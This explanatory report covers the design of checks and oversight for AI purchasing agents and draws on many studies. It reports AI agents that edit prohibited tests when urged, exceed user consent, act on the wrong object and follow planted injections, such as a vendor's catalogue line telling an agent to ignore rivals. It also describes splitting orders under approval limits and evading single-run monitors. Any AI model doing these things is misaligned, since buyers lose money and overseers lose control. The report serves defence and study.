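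The clearest harm in the study came from hostile feedback, not reviews. For some rarely used tools, there were too few data to rule out a substantial benefit or harm from reviews. In a third experiment, a coding agent that had just failed a test received either a neutral note or one urging it to edit the tests, which the rules prohibited. The hostile note raised the rate of violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failed attempt and by 9.4 points when only one attempt remained. It also had more effect when the code passed most of its tests than when it passed fewer than half. A checker's comments enter an agent's context much as these notes did, so a company should make sure suppliers cannot write to that channel.

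Several features of the study limit what a purchasing department can conclude from it. The agents were small models, and the reviewer was a newer model with more room to reason, so part of the gain may come from a better model redoing the work. In the phone experiment, Sawarni and colleagues examined 49 groups of calls without correcting for the number of comparisons. Even if reviews had no effect, we would expect two or three of the 49 intervals to exclude zero by chance. They also measured only success, so their results don't show whether reviews prevent false passes.

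### What happens after a block

When the checker flags a call, the harness can abort the run, or it can return the checker's reasons to the agent and let the agent continue. Mou and colleagues compared the two responses under prompt injection. In one of their tests, a user asks for a summary of the day's appointments, and a calendar entry contains a planted instruction to email a stranger first. The checker flags the email because it is unrelated to the summary.

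For an agent running on GPT-4o, the results on one set of such tasks were:

| Setup | Attacker's task completed | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 56% | 27% |
| Abort the run after a flag | 1% | 21% |
| Return the reasons to the agent | 1% | 43% |

Both forms of the check stopped nearly all the attacks, but aborting also halted legitimate work. The comparison is slightly uneven because the aborting setup had an extra filter for incoming text. On another set of attacks, giving the agent the full explanation instead of only a danger rating reduced the share of attackers' tasks it completed from 26 percent to 7 percent.

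Mou and colleagues report a 65 percent average reduction in harmful tool calls. This figure appears to be in percentage points, because their detailed results show the attack success rate falling by 16 to 88 points, with an average of 65, across two agents and three sets of attacks. They also report a gain of about 10 percent on users' own tasks, but the same six comparisons show gains of 0 to 16 points, with an average of 7.

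Some current models need this protection much more than others. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test by Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models with auto mode, but only 0.09 percent succeeded against the latest Claude models without it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, an automatic review of actions reduced the attack success rate from 19 to 6 percent. Anthropic commissioned the test but had no access to the scenarios beforehand. If a company's agent already resists nearly all injections, the company would have to justify checking each tool call mainly as a way to catch the agent's own mistakes.

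### An agent that checks itself

A company can also instruct the agent to check its own actions. Bandara, Gore and colleagues added such a check to Flowr, their ordering system for supermarkets (*Think Before You Act*, 2026). Software puts the relevant rules in the model's context and tells it to check every consequential action against them before proceeding. The model must write down its reasoning and decide whether to proceed, correct the action or escalate it to a person. Bandara and colleagues compare the agent to an employee who has internalised the company's rules and thinks before acting.

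Two of the four test scenarios resemble the chair purchase. In one, the procurement agent wants to place an order for $45,000. The rules require a person's approval above $10,000, so the agent should escalate. In the other, a deceptive input leads the agent to try to contact a supplier that isn't on the register of verified suppliers, and the agent should switch to one that is. The agent decided correctly in 9 of 10 runs of each scenario. The other two scenarios were a routine data lookup and a supply disruption. Across all four, the agent was right in 38 of 40 runs, and the check added an average of 0.65 seconds per action. In both failures, the model had found the right rules and identified the conflict, but then made the wrong decision.

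Nine out of ten is a poor result for rules that a few lines of code can enforce. With one failure in ten runs, the true failure rate could be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. The harness only has to compare 45,000 with 10,000, or look up the supplier in the register, and it will get the same result every time. Bandara and colleagues argue that rules work better inside the agent's reasoning than as an outside constraint, but they did not run an outside check on the same scenarios.

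Like any other instruction to the agent, a self-check makes violations less likely but cannot rule them out. If an injection causes the agent to contact a fraudulent supplier, it may also cause the agent to conclude that the rules allow the contact. The written reasoning comes from the same model, so an auditor can't treat it as independent confirmation. Bandara and colleagues acknowledge that decisions can vary between runs and that injections remain a danger. They recommend adding a deterministic layer wherever an application needs certainty.

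The self-check can still help find a compliant alternative. A fixed rule can block the unverified supplier, but the agent can look for a verified one that sells the same goods. The manager may want to know about the substitution, since the new supplier could be more expensive or slower to deliver.

### What approval rates prove

By default, Claude Code used to ask users to approve each command or file change. Anthropic reported that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and described the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, Anthropic put the acceptance rate at 97 percent.

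Neither figure proves that users were careless. If 3 percent of the requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 percent. Someone who rejected 3 percent at random would also approve 97 percent, but would let through nearly all the dangerous ones. An experimenter has to know which requests are dangerous to tell these reviewers apart.

Anthropic commissioned such an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). People became less attentive as requests accumulated, catching about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. They rejected just 6 commands that auto mode would have allowed, so adding their approval to auto mode would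 have raised the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

These testers worked in an artificial environment and risked nothing of their own, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the comparison. A manager accountable for a €12,000 purchase would probably read more carefully. But the decline over a session is a reason not to ask that manager to approve all 30 calls.

People object when the question seems worth their attention. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections surely reflect users' preferences rather than any danger in the plan, but they show that the users had read it. For the chairs, this favours one review of the plan before the search and one approval of an order listing the supplier, the total and the three quotes.

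Frequent approval requests also tempt people to turn off the checks. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were so broad that they allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks disabled. In purchasing, a manager tired of requests might similarly approve everything from a supplier in advance.

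Experienced users seem to move from approving every step to watching the agent and intervening. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Part of the shift away from approvals may reflect the default settings, since users who always wanted more autonomy had to learn how to turn the requests off. Interruption can work while an agent is comparing chairs, but it is a poor safeguard for an order, which may bind the buyer before anyone reacts.

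### False alarms over 30 calls

A checker that seldom errs on a single call can still stop many sound runs. Let *f* be the probability that it flags a harmless call and *n* the number of calls it checks. If its errors are independent, then

probability of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If the false alarm rate is 2 percent per call, the probability that a faultless run of 30 calls would stop at least once is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 percent.

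Published rates vary widely. Anthropic's auto mode first applies a fast filter, which flags 8.5 percent of harmless actions. A slower review then reconsiders what the filter has flagged, and the rate falls to 0.4 percent. Mou and colleagues' results on one set of attacked runs imply that their checker flagged about 7.4 percent of the safe calls. GPT-4o, which they tested as a checker on the same calls, caught every harmful call but also flagged 62 percent of the safe ones. Applied to the chair run, these rates would give:

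| False alarms per harmless call | Sound runs stopped if all 30 calls are checked | Sound runs stopped if only 5 calls are checked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (auto mode, both stages) | 11% | 2% |
| 2% (assumed) | 45% | 10% |
| 7.4% (Mou and colleagues' checker) | 90% | 32% |
| 8.5% (auto mode, fast filter alone) | 93% | 36% |

A checker's errors are unlikely to be independent. One that is too sensitive to new suppliers might wrongly flag the credit lookup, the vetting record and both orders in the same run, but nothing in a purchase from a known supplier. False alarms would then affect fewer runs but stop each of them repeatedly. In the extreme case, where a checker wrongly flags either every call in a run or none, a 2 percent false-alarm rate would stop only 2 percent of runs.

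Reducing false alarms usually means missing more unauthorised actions. Adding auto mode's second stage raised the share of unauthorised actions let through from 6.6 to 17 percent. That test covered only 52 real cases, so the true rate with the second stage could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the checker had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed changes does not authorise the agent to overwrite their history. A purchasing checker could make the same mistake by treating "Order 60 decent desk chairs" as approval of a particular supplier and a €12,000 bill.

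Real faults are rare, which makes the problem worse, as it did for Mohammadi's judges of whole runs. If one call in 1,000 is bad and the checker catches every bad call, a 2 percent false alarm rate still produces about 20 false alarms for each bad call caught.

How long an alarm delays a purchase depends on who has to resolve it. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually finds another way, so a false alarm adds one more attempt. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to step in. An automatic check like Bandara and colleagues' would add about 20 seconds to the chair run if it covered all 30 calls. If every alarm had to wait for a manager, one alarm could hold up the purchase until the next morning.

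### Choosing which calls to check

A company can reduce false alarms by checking fewer calls. Each extra check can raise a false alarm, often without improving the chances of catching a particular leak. For example, the email that reveals the budget is checked only once, and checking the eight searches before it adds eight chances for a false alarm without making the leak easier to detect.

Anthropic chooses which calls to check by their possible consequences. In auto mode, actions that only read or search files skip the checker, as do edits inside the user's project, because the user can review and reverse them. Most other actions, including those that reach outside services, go to the checker. A purchasing version might let the agent read catalogues and file quotes freely, and check only the three emails and two orders that reach suppliers. With a 2 percent false alarm rate, false alarms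 would then stop about 10 percent of sound runs, down from 45 percent.

Sawarni and colleagues' results show a weakness in this selection. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing customer and order lookups improved the outcome, even though a lookup changes no record. An agent that has opened the wrong customer's file may get every later step wrong. In the chair run, call 27 could retrieve the credit record of a different company with a similar name, and the order that followed would then look properly vetted. To find the calls worth reviewing, a company could repeat the experiment in a simulation of its own purchasing system, assigning reviews at random and keeping those that improve the results.

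The choice also depends on the rule. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, propose a test for deciding whether to enforce a requirement during a run. They derived it from a review of 24 sources and did not test it experimentally. In words, their condition is:

suitable for a check before the act = observable **and** decidable **and** timely

"Observable" means the harness can detect the relevant event by the time the agent acts, "decidable" means the rule is clear enough to automate, and "timely" means a check can reduce the risk without defeating the task. If a requirement fails any of these conditions but the log preserves enough evidence, Koch and Wellbrock assign it to a later audit. If compliance depends on contested or context-dependent judgement, they assign it to people. They warn that overly aggressive checks can make an agent less successful without making it much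 more trustworthy.

The €10,000 limit on a single order meets all three conditions. The ban on revealing the budget mostly does, although a model may have to judge the wording. The demand for a "reliable" supplier does not meet the decidability condition, because nobody has defined "reliable". The harness can record the agent's filter of 500 reviews and could hold the search before it runs, but a checker has no purchasing rule for judging whether 500 is right. A company that chooses which calls to check by their immediate consequences would not check that search, even though it removes 35 of the 40 suppliers.

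## Which violations show only across steps or across orders?

The €10,000 limit failed in the chair run because the harness compared it with each €6,000 order, not with their total. The $10,000 threshold that Bandara and colleagues gave their procurement agent leaves the same gap, since five orders of $9,000 each would all stay below it.

Buyers were tempted to split orders long before AI agents existed. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) studies the manipulation of value thresholds in Colombian public procurement. Colombian law sets the threshold for open tenders at 280 to 1,000 monthly minimum wages, depending on the public body's budget, so a buyer who keeps a contract just below it can avoid the tender.

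### Adding up the orders

A rule against splitting has to take earlier orders into account. Kaptein and colleagues estimate the probability of a violation with a function that can do this, because the path so far is one of its inputs. Another input is the state of the organisation, a record of relevant facts that all the company's agents share. Kaptein and colleagues require the function to return the same result for the same inputs, so that an auditor can reproduce each result later.

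For the chairs, the function could return 1 if the path contains no approval and the orders so far, plus the proposed one, total more than €10,000. Otherwise it would return 0.

| Input or result | Call 29 | Call 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Path so far | 28 calls, no order, no approval | 29 calls, one order for €6,000, no approval |
| Proposed action | Order for €6,000 | Order for €6,000 |
| Running total | €6,000 | €12,000 |
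| Result | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary permission list that lets the agent place orders would return 0 for call 29, call 30 and a hundredth order. Kaptein and colleagues therefore treat permissions as the special case in which the function ignores the path, the details of the action and the shared record. The company's €10,000 limit uses one detail of the action, the price of the proposed order, but also ignores the path.

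To apply the path rule, the harness can store the running total and whether a manager has approved the purchase, and update both after each call, instead of rereading 29 calls. *APEX* (2026) describes a payment system for agents that uses this kind of rule, blocking a request if the day's spending plus the new amount exceeds the daily budget. *AIP* (2026) describes a protocol for delegating authority between agents. Each digital token carries a spending ceiling, but the token's verifier does not track cumulative spending, so the surrounding software has to.

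The period a rule covers matters as much as the total. An agent could evade a daily budget by placing the second order the next morning. But if the company counted everything it bought from a supplier in a year, the rule would soon stop every small order from a regular supplier. A rule for the chairs might add up all office furniture orders over 30 days, except those a manager has already approved.

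Even with a good running total, the harness stops the agent only at call 30, after the first 30 chairs are on order. If the manager then rejects the supplier, the company has half the chairs it needs from a supplier it doesn't want. The harness could prevent this by estimating the cost of the whole purchase at call 29. The manager asked for 60 chairs and the agent proposes to pay €200 each, so the expected total is already €12,000.

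Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, tested different responses to such limits in a simulated procurement task run with 50 random seeds. The harness blocked any action that would break an absolute limit, but the agent could exceed soft limits, which applied over a window. Slowing the agent down after an overrun reduced overruns of the soft limits by 89.5 percent compared with a system that only evaluated rules. Besanson attributes the gain to the choice and placement of the response, and says the simulation doesn't estimate performance in a real purchasing department.

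When several rules apply to one action, Kaptein and colleagues combine their results, *π*₁ to *π*ₖ:

probability of at least one violation = 1 − (1 − *π*₁)(1 − *π*₂) … (1 − *π*ₖ)

If three rules each return 0.2, the combined probability is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. Three low scores could together stop an order that none of them would have stopped alone. The formula also assumes the rules are independent. Kaptein and colleagues note that current systems return rough severity scores, which nobody has calibrated against actual violations. They advise companies to log a new rule's results for a while before letting it block anything.

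### One action, one run or many runs

Purchasing rules differ in how much a checker has to observe before it can find a violation:

| Rule | Evidence of a violation |
|---|---|
| No chair may cost more than €250 | One order |
| The agent must collect three quotes before ordering | One run, up to the order |
| Purchases above €10,000 need approval | All orders for the same need, possibly from several runs |
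| A supplier's place in a list must not affect the choice | Several runs with the same offers in different positions |

Computer scientists call the first three rules safety properties, which means that any violation happens by a definite point and nothing afterward can undo it. If the agent orders after two quotes, it has broken the three-quote rule, and a third quote an hour later doesn't change that. The approval rule is also a safety property if the checker treats the company's whole order history as one run.

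A requirement such as "the agent must eventually answer every supplier" can't be violated at any particular moment, because an agent that hasn't answered yet still could. Adding a five-day deadline makes it a safety property, because the agent violates it if a supplier is still unanswered at the end of the fifth day.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) draws on computer scientist Fred Schneider's classical result that a monitor that observes a single run and can halt it can enforce only safety properties. The three-quote rule is a safety property, so the monitor can enforce it by counting the quotes and halting the run if the agent tries to order too early.

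The rule about list position requires a comparison. Michael Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term "hyperproperty" for requirements on sets of runs, or, as Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, put it, requirements that relate multiple executions. For the chairs, the rule would be:

if runs *t* and *t*′ have the same request and the same offers, the agent chooses the same supplier in *t* and *t*′

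Suppose the two runs list the suppliers in different orders, and the agent chooses supplier B when B is at the top and supplier C when C is at the top. Both choices may be sensible, and neither log contains a mistake, so the violation appears only when someone compares the logs.

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that checks runs one at a time can't detect this kind of violation without false alarms. Their proof concerns an assistant that must not let private information affect what it discloses, but the same reasoning applies here. Any run agrees with itself, so a single run always satisfies the rule. Flagging a single run is therefore always a false alarm, and a monitor that avoids false alarms never detects a violation, even with a better language model.

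In an example from Pandey and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to arrange a meeting and lets it share which times are free. The same times are free in two runs, but in one run a busy period is a confidential interview. If the assistant offers different times in the two runs, the secret has influenced its message. Nine language models approved nearly all the actions in such pairs when they judged each action separately, but flagged the problem when they received both runs together. None of the six existing safeguards that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs.

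Another of their experiments is closer to order splitting. In 22 of 60 runs, an agent running on an openly available model combined individually permitted steps in a way that exceeded the user's consent. A guard that checked only whether actions fitted the user's intention made no measurable difference, while one that accounted for the combination eliminated the violations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every type of violation in their tests without such a guard.

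An agent built on a language model may choose differently even when nothing has changed, so a company has to ask whether a supplier's *probability* of being chosen depends on its position. Pandey and colleagues show that one run can't answer this question, because some fair agent and some biased agent could each have produced it. Comparing many runs gives statistical evidence, with the usual risk of error.

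### Forty orders at the wrong price

Repeated orders can also cause a large loss without any attempt to evade a limit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives an illustrative case. A manufacturer's agent is allowed to reorder supplies for up to 50,000 Indian rupees (INR) per order. A vendor plants an instruction in its catalogue page to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and buys from the vendor at 20 percent above the market price forty times before the monthly review.

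Darapaneni and colleagues give no total loss, but if every order is at the cap, the company spends INR 2,000,000. At market prices, the same goods would cost about INR 1,667,000 (2,000,000 / 1.2). The company therefore overpays by about INR 333,000 in total, but by no more than about INR 8,300 on any single order.

The cap limits the damage from each order but not the number of orders. Lowering it to INR 10,000 might not help, because an agent that needs the same supplies could place 200 orders instead of 40. A monthly spending limit of INR 500,000 would stop the agent at the eleventh order. If the 40 orders were spread evenly over 20 working days, a daily review could catch the problem after two orders and an overpayment of about INR 17,000.

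This problem is detectable in the first order, unlike a bias towards the top of a list. A checker with an independent market price could see that the vendor charges 20 percent too much. The agent's log would be a poor substitute, because it would show a rival marked as unavailable and a sensible purchase from the only vendor left. Darapaneni and colleagues contrast a clerk, who misreads one page and makes one bad order, with the agent, which repeats the error until someone corrects the page or stops the agent.

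### How positions and labels affect the choice

Experiments with simulated shops show that agents can favour sellers for reasons the buyer never gave. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online store that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels, and asked three models to pick a product for a typical person. Because the changes were random, differences in the models' choices measure the effects of those changes.

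All three models preferred products in the top row, but they favoured different columns. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to one of the two middle places in the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to select it, up from 4.5 percent. A place in the top row offset roughly a doubling of the price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but a price increase of only about 17 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

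Labels mattered too. These are the effects on a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10 percent of the time:

| Model | With a "Sponsored" label | With an "Overall Pick" label |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% |

More reviews also made a product more attractive. A seller whose review count doubled could charge 17 to 37 percent more, depending on the model, without losing sales. The chair agent's filter of 500 reviews is a cruder version of the same preference.

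Allouah and colleagues found that telling the models to ignore position made little difference. Position effects also persisted when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain data list, which is probably closer to how a purchasing agent gets its offers.

The order in which offers arrive can matter even more. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market by Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), agents searched for restaurants or contractors, talked to the businesses' own agents and paid for an offer. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among three identical businesses, regardless of their place in the search results. But across all the models tested, agents accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time, and hardly ever the third. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the agents took the first acceptable offer without really comparing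 it with the others.

For the chairs, a path rule would help. If the harness refuses any order until three quotes are on file, the fastest supplier can't win just because the agent stopped waiting. An agent could still prefer the first quote after opening all three, and only comparing runs would reveal that.

More recent results on position vary widely between models:

- *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found that models recommended a hotel 2.1 to 3.7 percentage points less often in places two to five than in first place. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the advantage of first place was about 26 points.
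- In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), agents chose between software tools with neutral descriptions. OpenAI's models and DeepSeek picked the first tool in 80 to 97 percent of trials, but Claude did so in only 21 percent because it favoured the second. Order mattered most when the descriptions gave no other basis for a choice.
- *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tested question answering and not shopping. It found large models such as GPT-5.2 much less affected than small ones, and models that reason at length before answering "almost immune".

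Position may still bias choices from long lists. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that most models concentrated their answers near the start of lists of 160 candidates, though the candidates were not products. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports a song-choice experiment in which position affected humans more than AI agents. A company that replaces a human buyer with a recent model may therefore reduce this bias.

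Sellers' claims seem to be a more persistent problem than position. According to *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), changing positions moved Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by only one or two points. In the shopping tests, claims such as "Sold 50k+ units" reduced accuracy by 18.5 to 24.5 points across the models.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the effect of such claims in money. They showed models two matched products, added a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one of them, and raised its price until the models chose it only half the time. In six conditions, the favoured product won at least 95 percent of the trials at equal prices, but the price increases that cancelled this advantage ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent. If the effect were the same for €200 chairs, the strongest sentence would offset a price increase of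 almost €43 a chair, or about €2,570 for 60. The products were headphones and coffee machines, and the models included several old ones, so these amounts are a better guide to the scale of the problem than to a current agent's behaviour.

### How many orders reveal a bias

Suppose the chair company always considers five suppliers and the harness shuffles them before the agent reads the list. An agent that ignores position would choose the first supplier listed in 20 percent of its purchases. If the agent actually chooses it 30 percent of the time, how many purchases would an auditor need to examine to notice the difference?

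The answer depends on how much error the auditor accepts. With a significance level of 5 percent, a fair agent has a 5 percent chance of looking biased. With a power of 80 percent, an agent whose true figure is 30 percent has an 80 percent chance of being detected. A standard approximation then gives

*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7)) / (0.3 − 0.2)]² ≈ 137

At one furniture order a month, the company would need more than 11 years to detect the bias. The manufacturer with forty orders a month would need about three and a half months. A bias of 26 points, like that of Gemini 2.0 Flash in the hotel study, would take about 22 orders to detect, but a bias of 3 points would take about 1,440.

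The calculation requires shuffling because if a catalogue puts the best offers first, a fair agent would also choose the first supplier more than 20 percent of the time. It also assumes that the purchases are independent, which they aren't if the agent's memory includes a satisfactory purchase from supplier B last month. A new model version can make the old data useless. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

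The company can simulate the 137 chair purchases by giving the agent the same request and offers, shuffling the list each time and recording the choice without placing an order. Chalupa and colleagues use a related idea in their monitoring method, which can compare observed runs with constructed ones. Raising the first supplier's price in the simulation, as Buecheler and colleagues did for labelled products, would also show how much a bias could cost.

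Shuffling live lists is useful even without a test, because it prevents any one supplier from benefiting from its position every time. It doesn't improve the agent's choices, and it can't neutralise a sales claim, which stays with the supplier wherever that supplier appears in the list.

### Missing records and unforeseen patterns

A path rule can use only what the harness records. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, applied five general rules to logs from existing security tests. Each rule required an earlier approval or confirmation for some kind of risky action. For payments, it amounts to:

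for every run with a payment: someone gave approval earlier in the run

On AgentDojo, a set of tests in which attackers plant instructions for agents, the rules flagged 70.1 percent of the successful prompt injection attacks on GPT-4o and 29.3 percent of the harmless runs. In the banking tests, they flagged 97.4 percent of the successful attacks and 79.2 percent of the harmless runs. The AgentDojo logs contain no approvals, so the rules simply searched for risky actions of any kind. Similarly, if the chair company's manager approved purchases by phone and nobody entered the approvals in the system, a path rule would stop every properly approved order above €10,000.

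A recorded approval must also cover the item being bought. Under a general rule, a manager's approval of a desk might count as approval of the chairs. Kekatos and colleagues can write more specific rules that tie an approval to one object and a period of time. They also tested a check that a payee's details came from a trustworthy source earlier in the run. A single planted line defeated a simple version of this check in 94 to 99 percent of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The check worked again once it required the details to come from the lookup that was supposed to produce them. For a furniture supplier, this would mean taking the bank account from the company's register and rejecting one that appears only in an email.

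Detecting order splitting across several agents requires a shared, up-to-date record. Suppose two departments' agents each order 30 chairs at the same moment. If each harness reads a total of €0 before the other has recorded its €6,000, both orders pass. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that the shared record in their own reference system can lag when many agents are active. The company could avoid the problem by reserving the money in the shared record before either agent may order, though this would add some delay.

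Whoever writes the rule also has to anticipate the pattern. A total for each supplier misses an agent that buys 30 chairs from each of two suppliers. A total for "desk chairs" may miss an order filed under "seating". Kaptein and colleagues assume that current agents don't plan around the rules, but warn that an agent with a long memory and access to its own scores could learn to take steps that each look harmless. A company can add a rule after it discovers such a pattern, but by then the orders that revealed it have already gone out.

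The same is true of comparisons between runs. An auditor who compares hundreds of purchases might notice that the agent never orders from manufacturers that sell only to businesses, but only with a record of which suppliers those are and a reason to think that a filter requiring 500 online reviews might exclude them.

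## What happens when an instruction is ambiguous?

The manager could have rejected the filter of 500 online reviews in seconds if the agent had shown it before searching. A company can govern such interpretations directly by having the agent write them down, ask about them or wait for approval.

### From a word to a filter setting

A catalogue search can't use the word "reliable". It needs a field and a value, such as "number of reviews: at least 500". The agent therefore turns each vague phrase into a setting, although other settings would fit the phrase at least as well:

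| Phrase | A setting the agent might use | Another reasonable setting | What the difference could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reliable" | At least 500 online reviews | A record of on-time deliveries to offices | Which suppliers the agent considers |
| "about €200" | At most €200 | At most €215 | Up to €900 for 60 chairs, and perhaps a sturdier chair |
| "as soon as possible" | First chairs within 10 days | All 60 before staff move in, six weeks from now | Whether there is time for an approval |

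A checker would find little to object to in the log after the search. By comparing the later calls with the purchasing rules, the checker could find the split order but not the 35 missing suppliers, because all of those calls start from the shortlist.

A purchase can look valid even when it breaks an explicit preference. In a simulated purchase from *Agentic Commerce World* (2026), the buyer set a maximum price of $140 and a minimum warranty of 12 months, and told the agent to put quality first among products that met both limits. Claude Sonnet 5 found two such products, one at $91 with a quality score of 82 and one at $108 with a score of 96, and bought the cheaper one. The platform accepted the order because it met both limits and the agent had permission to buy. A checker with both quality scores could find that mistake, but if the buyer had asked for a "reliable" product instead, the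 checker would have no score for reliability to compare.

An agent that relies on memory can add criteria the buyer never set. *Shopping Companion* (2026) describes an agent that searched old conversations and treated isolated sentences, including one that mentioned neon pink, as confirmed preferences. It did not open the full conversations, where the user may only have discussed the options. An agent can also misread the kind of request it has received. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system for generating safety tests, includes cases in which an agent takes a feasibility question or a request for a comparison as permission to act. If the manager had only asked who could supply 60 chairs, any order would have been a mistake.

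### What can be unclear

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, divide the information in an instruction into three parts. The goal is the result the user wants, the context is the information the agent needs to produce it, and the constraints are the limits on what the agent may do. Each can be ambiguous, with several reasonable readings, or missing. For the chairs, the gaps might look like this:

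| Part | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Sort out chairs for the new floor", which could mean ordering them or recommending some | "The new floor opens in March" |
| Context | "Deliver to the Berlin office", when the company has two there | No delivery address |
| Constraints | "Get approval for large purchases" | No mention of an approval rule |

"Reliable" is hard to place in this scheme. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026) would probably call it an unclear constraint, because it puts undefined thresholds such as "top customers" in that category. Huang and colleagues reserve the category for permissions, approval rules and things the agent must leave intact, so their results on constraints apply more directly to the €10,000 rule and the secrecy of the budget than to the choice of supplier.

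Pu and colleagues found that vague wording such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, while deleting the detail entirely could make them notice it was missing. If the manager had written "Order 60 chairs from", the agent would probably have asked for the supplier's name. The word "reliable" completes the sentence without identifying a supplier, so the agent may not notice that it needs to ask.

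### How unclear instructions affect agents' work

AM-Bench measures the effect of each kind of gap. Huang and colleagues took 48 office and computing tasks, such as scheduling meetings and setting folder permissions, and wrote one complete version and six unclear versions of each. They ran five models in each of four harnesses, three times per version, for 20,160 runs in total. A run counted as complete if it produced the required result and took the required steps. It counted as compliant if the agent broke none of the constraints in the complete version. A run that was both complete and compliant counted as a success.

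| Instruction | Complete | Compliant | Success | Agent asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
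| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

On average, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points, while unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0 points. Among the runs that agents completed under unclear constraints, 77.5 percent were false passes, meaning they broke at least one intended constraint. Unclear context mainly made agents search longer, and they processed about 62 percent more text than with full instructions.

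The scoring explains part of these effects. Huang and colleagues judged every run against the complete instruction, including constraints that the agent never received. In a meeting-scheduling task, the incomplete instruction left out a ban on opening protected files and told the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that did so failed. The zero success rate therefore shows what can happen when someone leaves out a rule. It doesn't show that agents disregard rules they know, since they complied in 98.7 percent of runs when they had the full instructions.

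One task asked for the number of lines in a file, and its ambiguous version asked for "a suitable summary". An agent that sensibly described the file's contents would have failed. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that stopped to ask did not complete its task.

Tests with clear instructions can also mislead a company choosing a model. Of the five models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the two highest success rates with full instructions but the two lowest average rates across the six unclear versions.

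### Guessing which object the user meant

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a mistake closer to choosing the wrong supplier. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, contains 2,208 prompts in 69 families of software operations tasks, such as deleting an old copy of some code or restarting a service. The 32 versions in each family differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its target, and how far the consequences of a mistake would spread. An agent violates a boundary if it changes the wrong object or does more than the task requires.

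Ji and colleagues report violations in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which the agent acted, depending on the combination of model and harness. Their abstract gives this range as a share of all runs, but their detailed results match the introduction, which counts only runs in which the agent acted. DeepSeek-v4, for example, acted in 83.0 percent of its runs and violated a boundary in 46.3 percent, and 46.3 / 83.0 is 55.8 percent. As a share of all runs, violations ranged from 27.0 to 46.3 percent.

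Unclear targets hurt the agent's performance the most. When the instruction named a unique target, 67.9 percent of the runs in which the agent acted were correct and stayed within bounds. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", the share was only 8.6 percent. Unclear wording about the action lowered the share from 50.9 to 29.4 percent.

The agents' willingness to act hardly depended on how much damage a mistake could do. They acted in 65.5 percent of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained and in 64.0 percent when it would have reached shared systems. If purchasing agents behave the same way, a large order won't make them more careful with a vague instruction, so the harness has to treat large orders differently.

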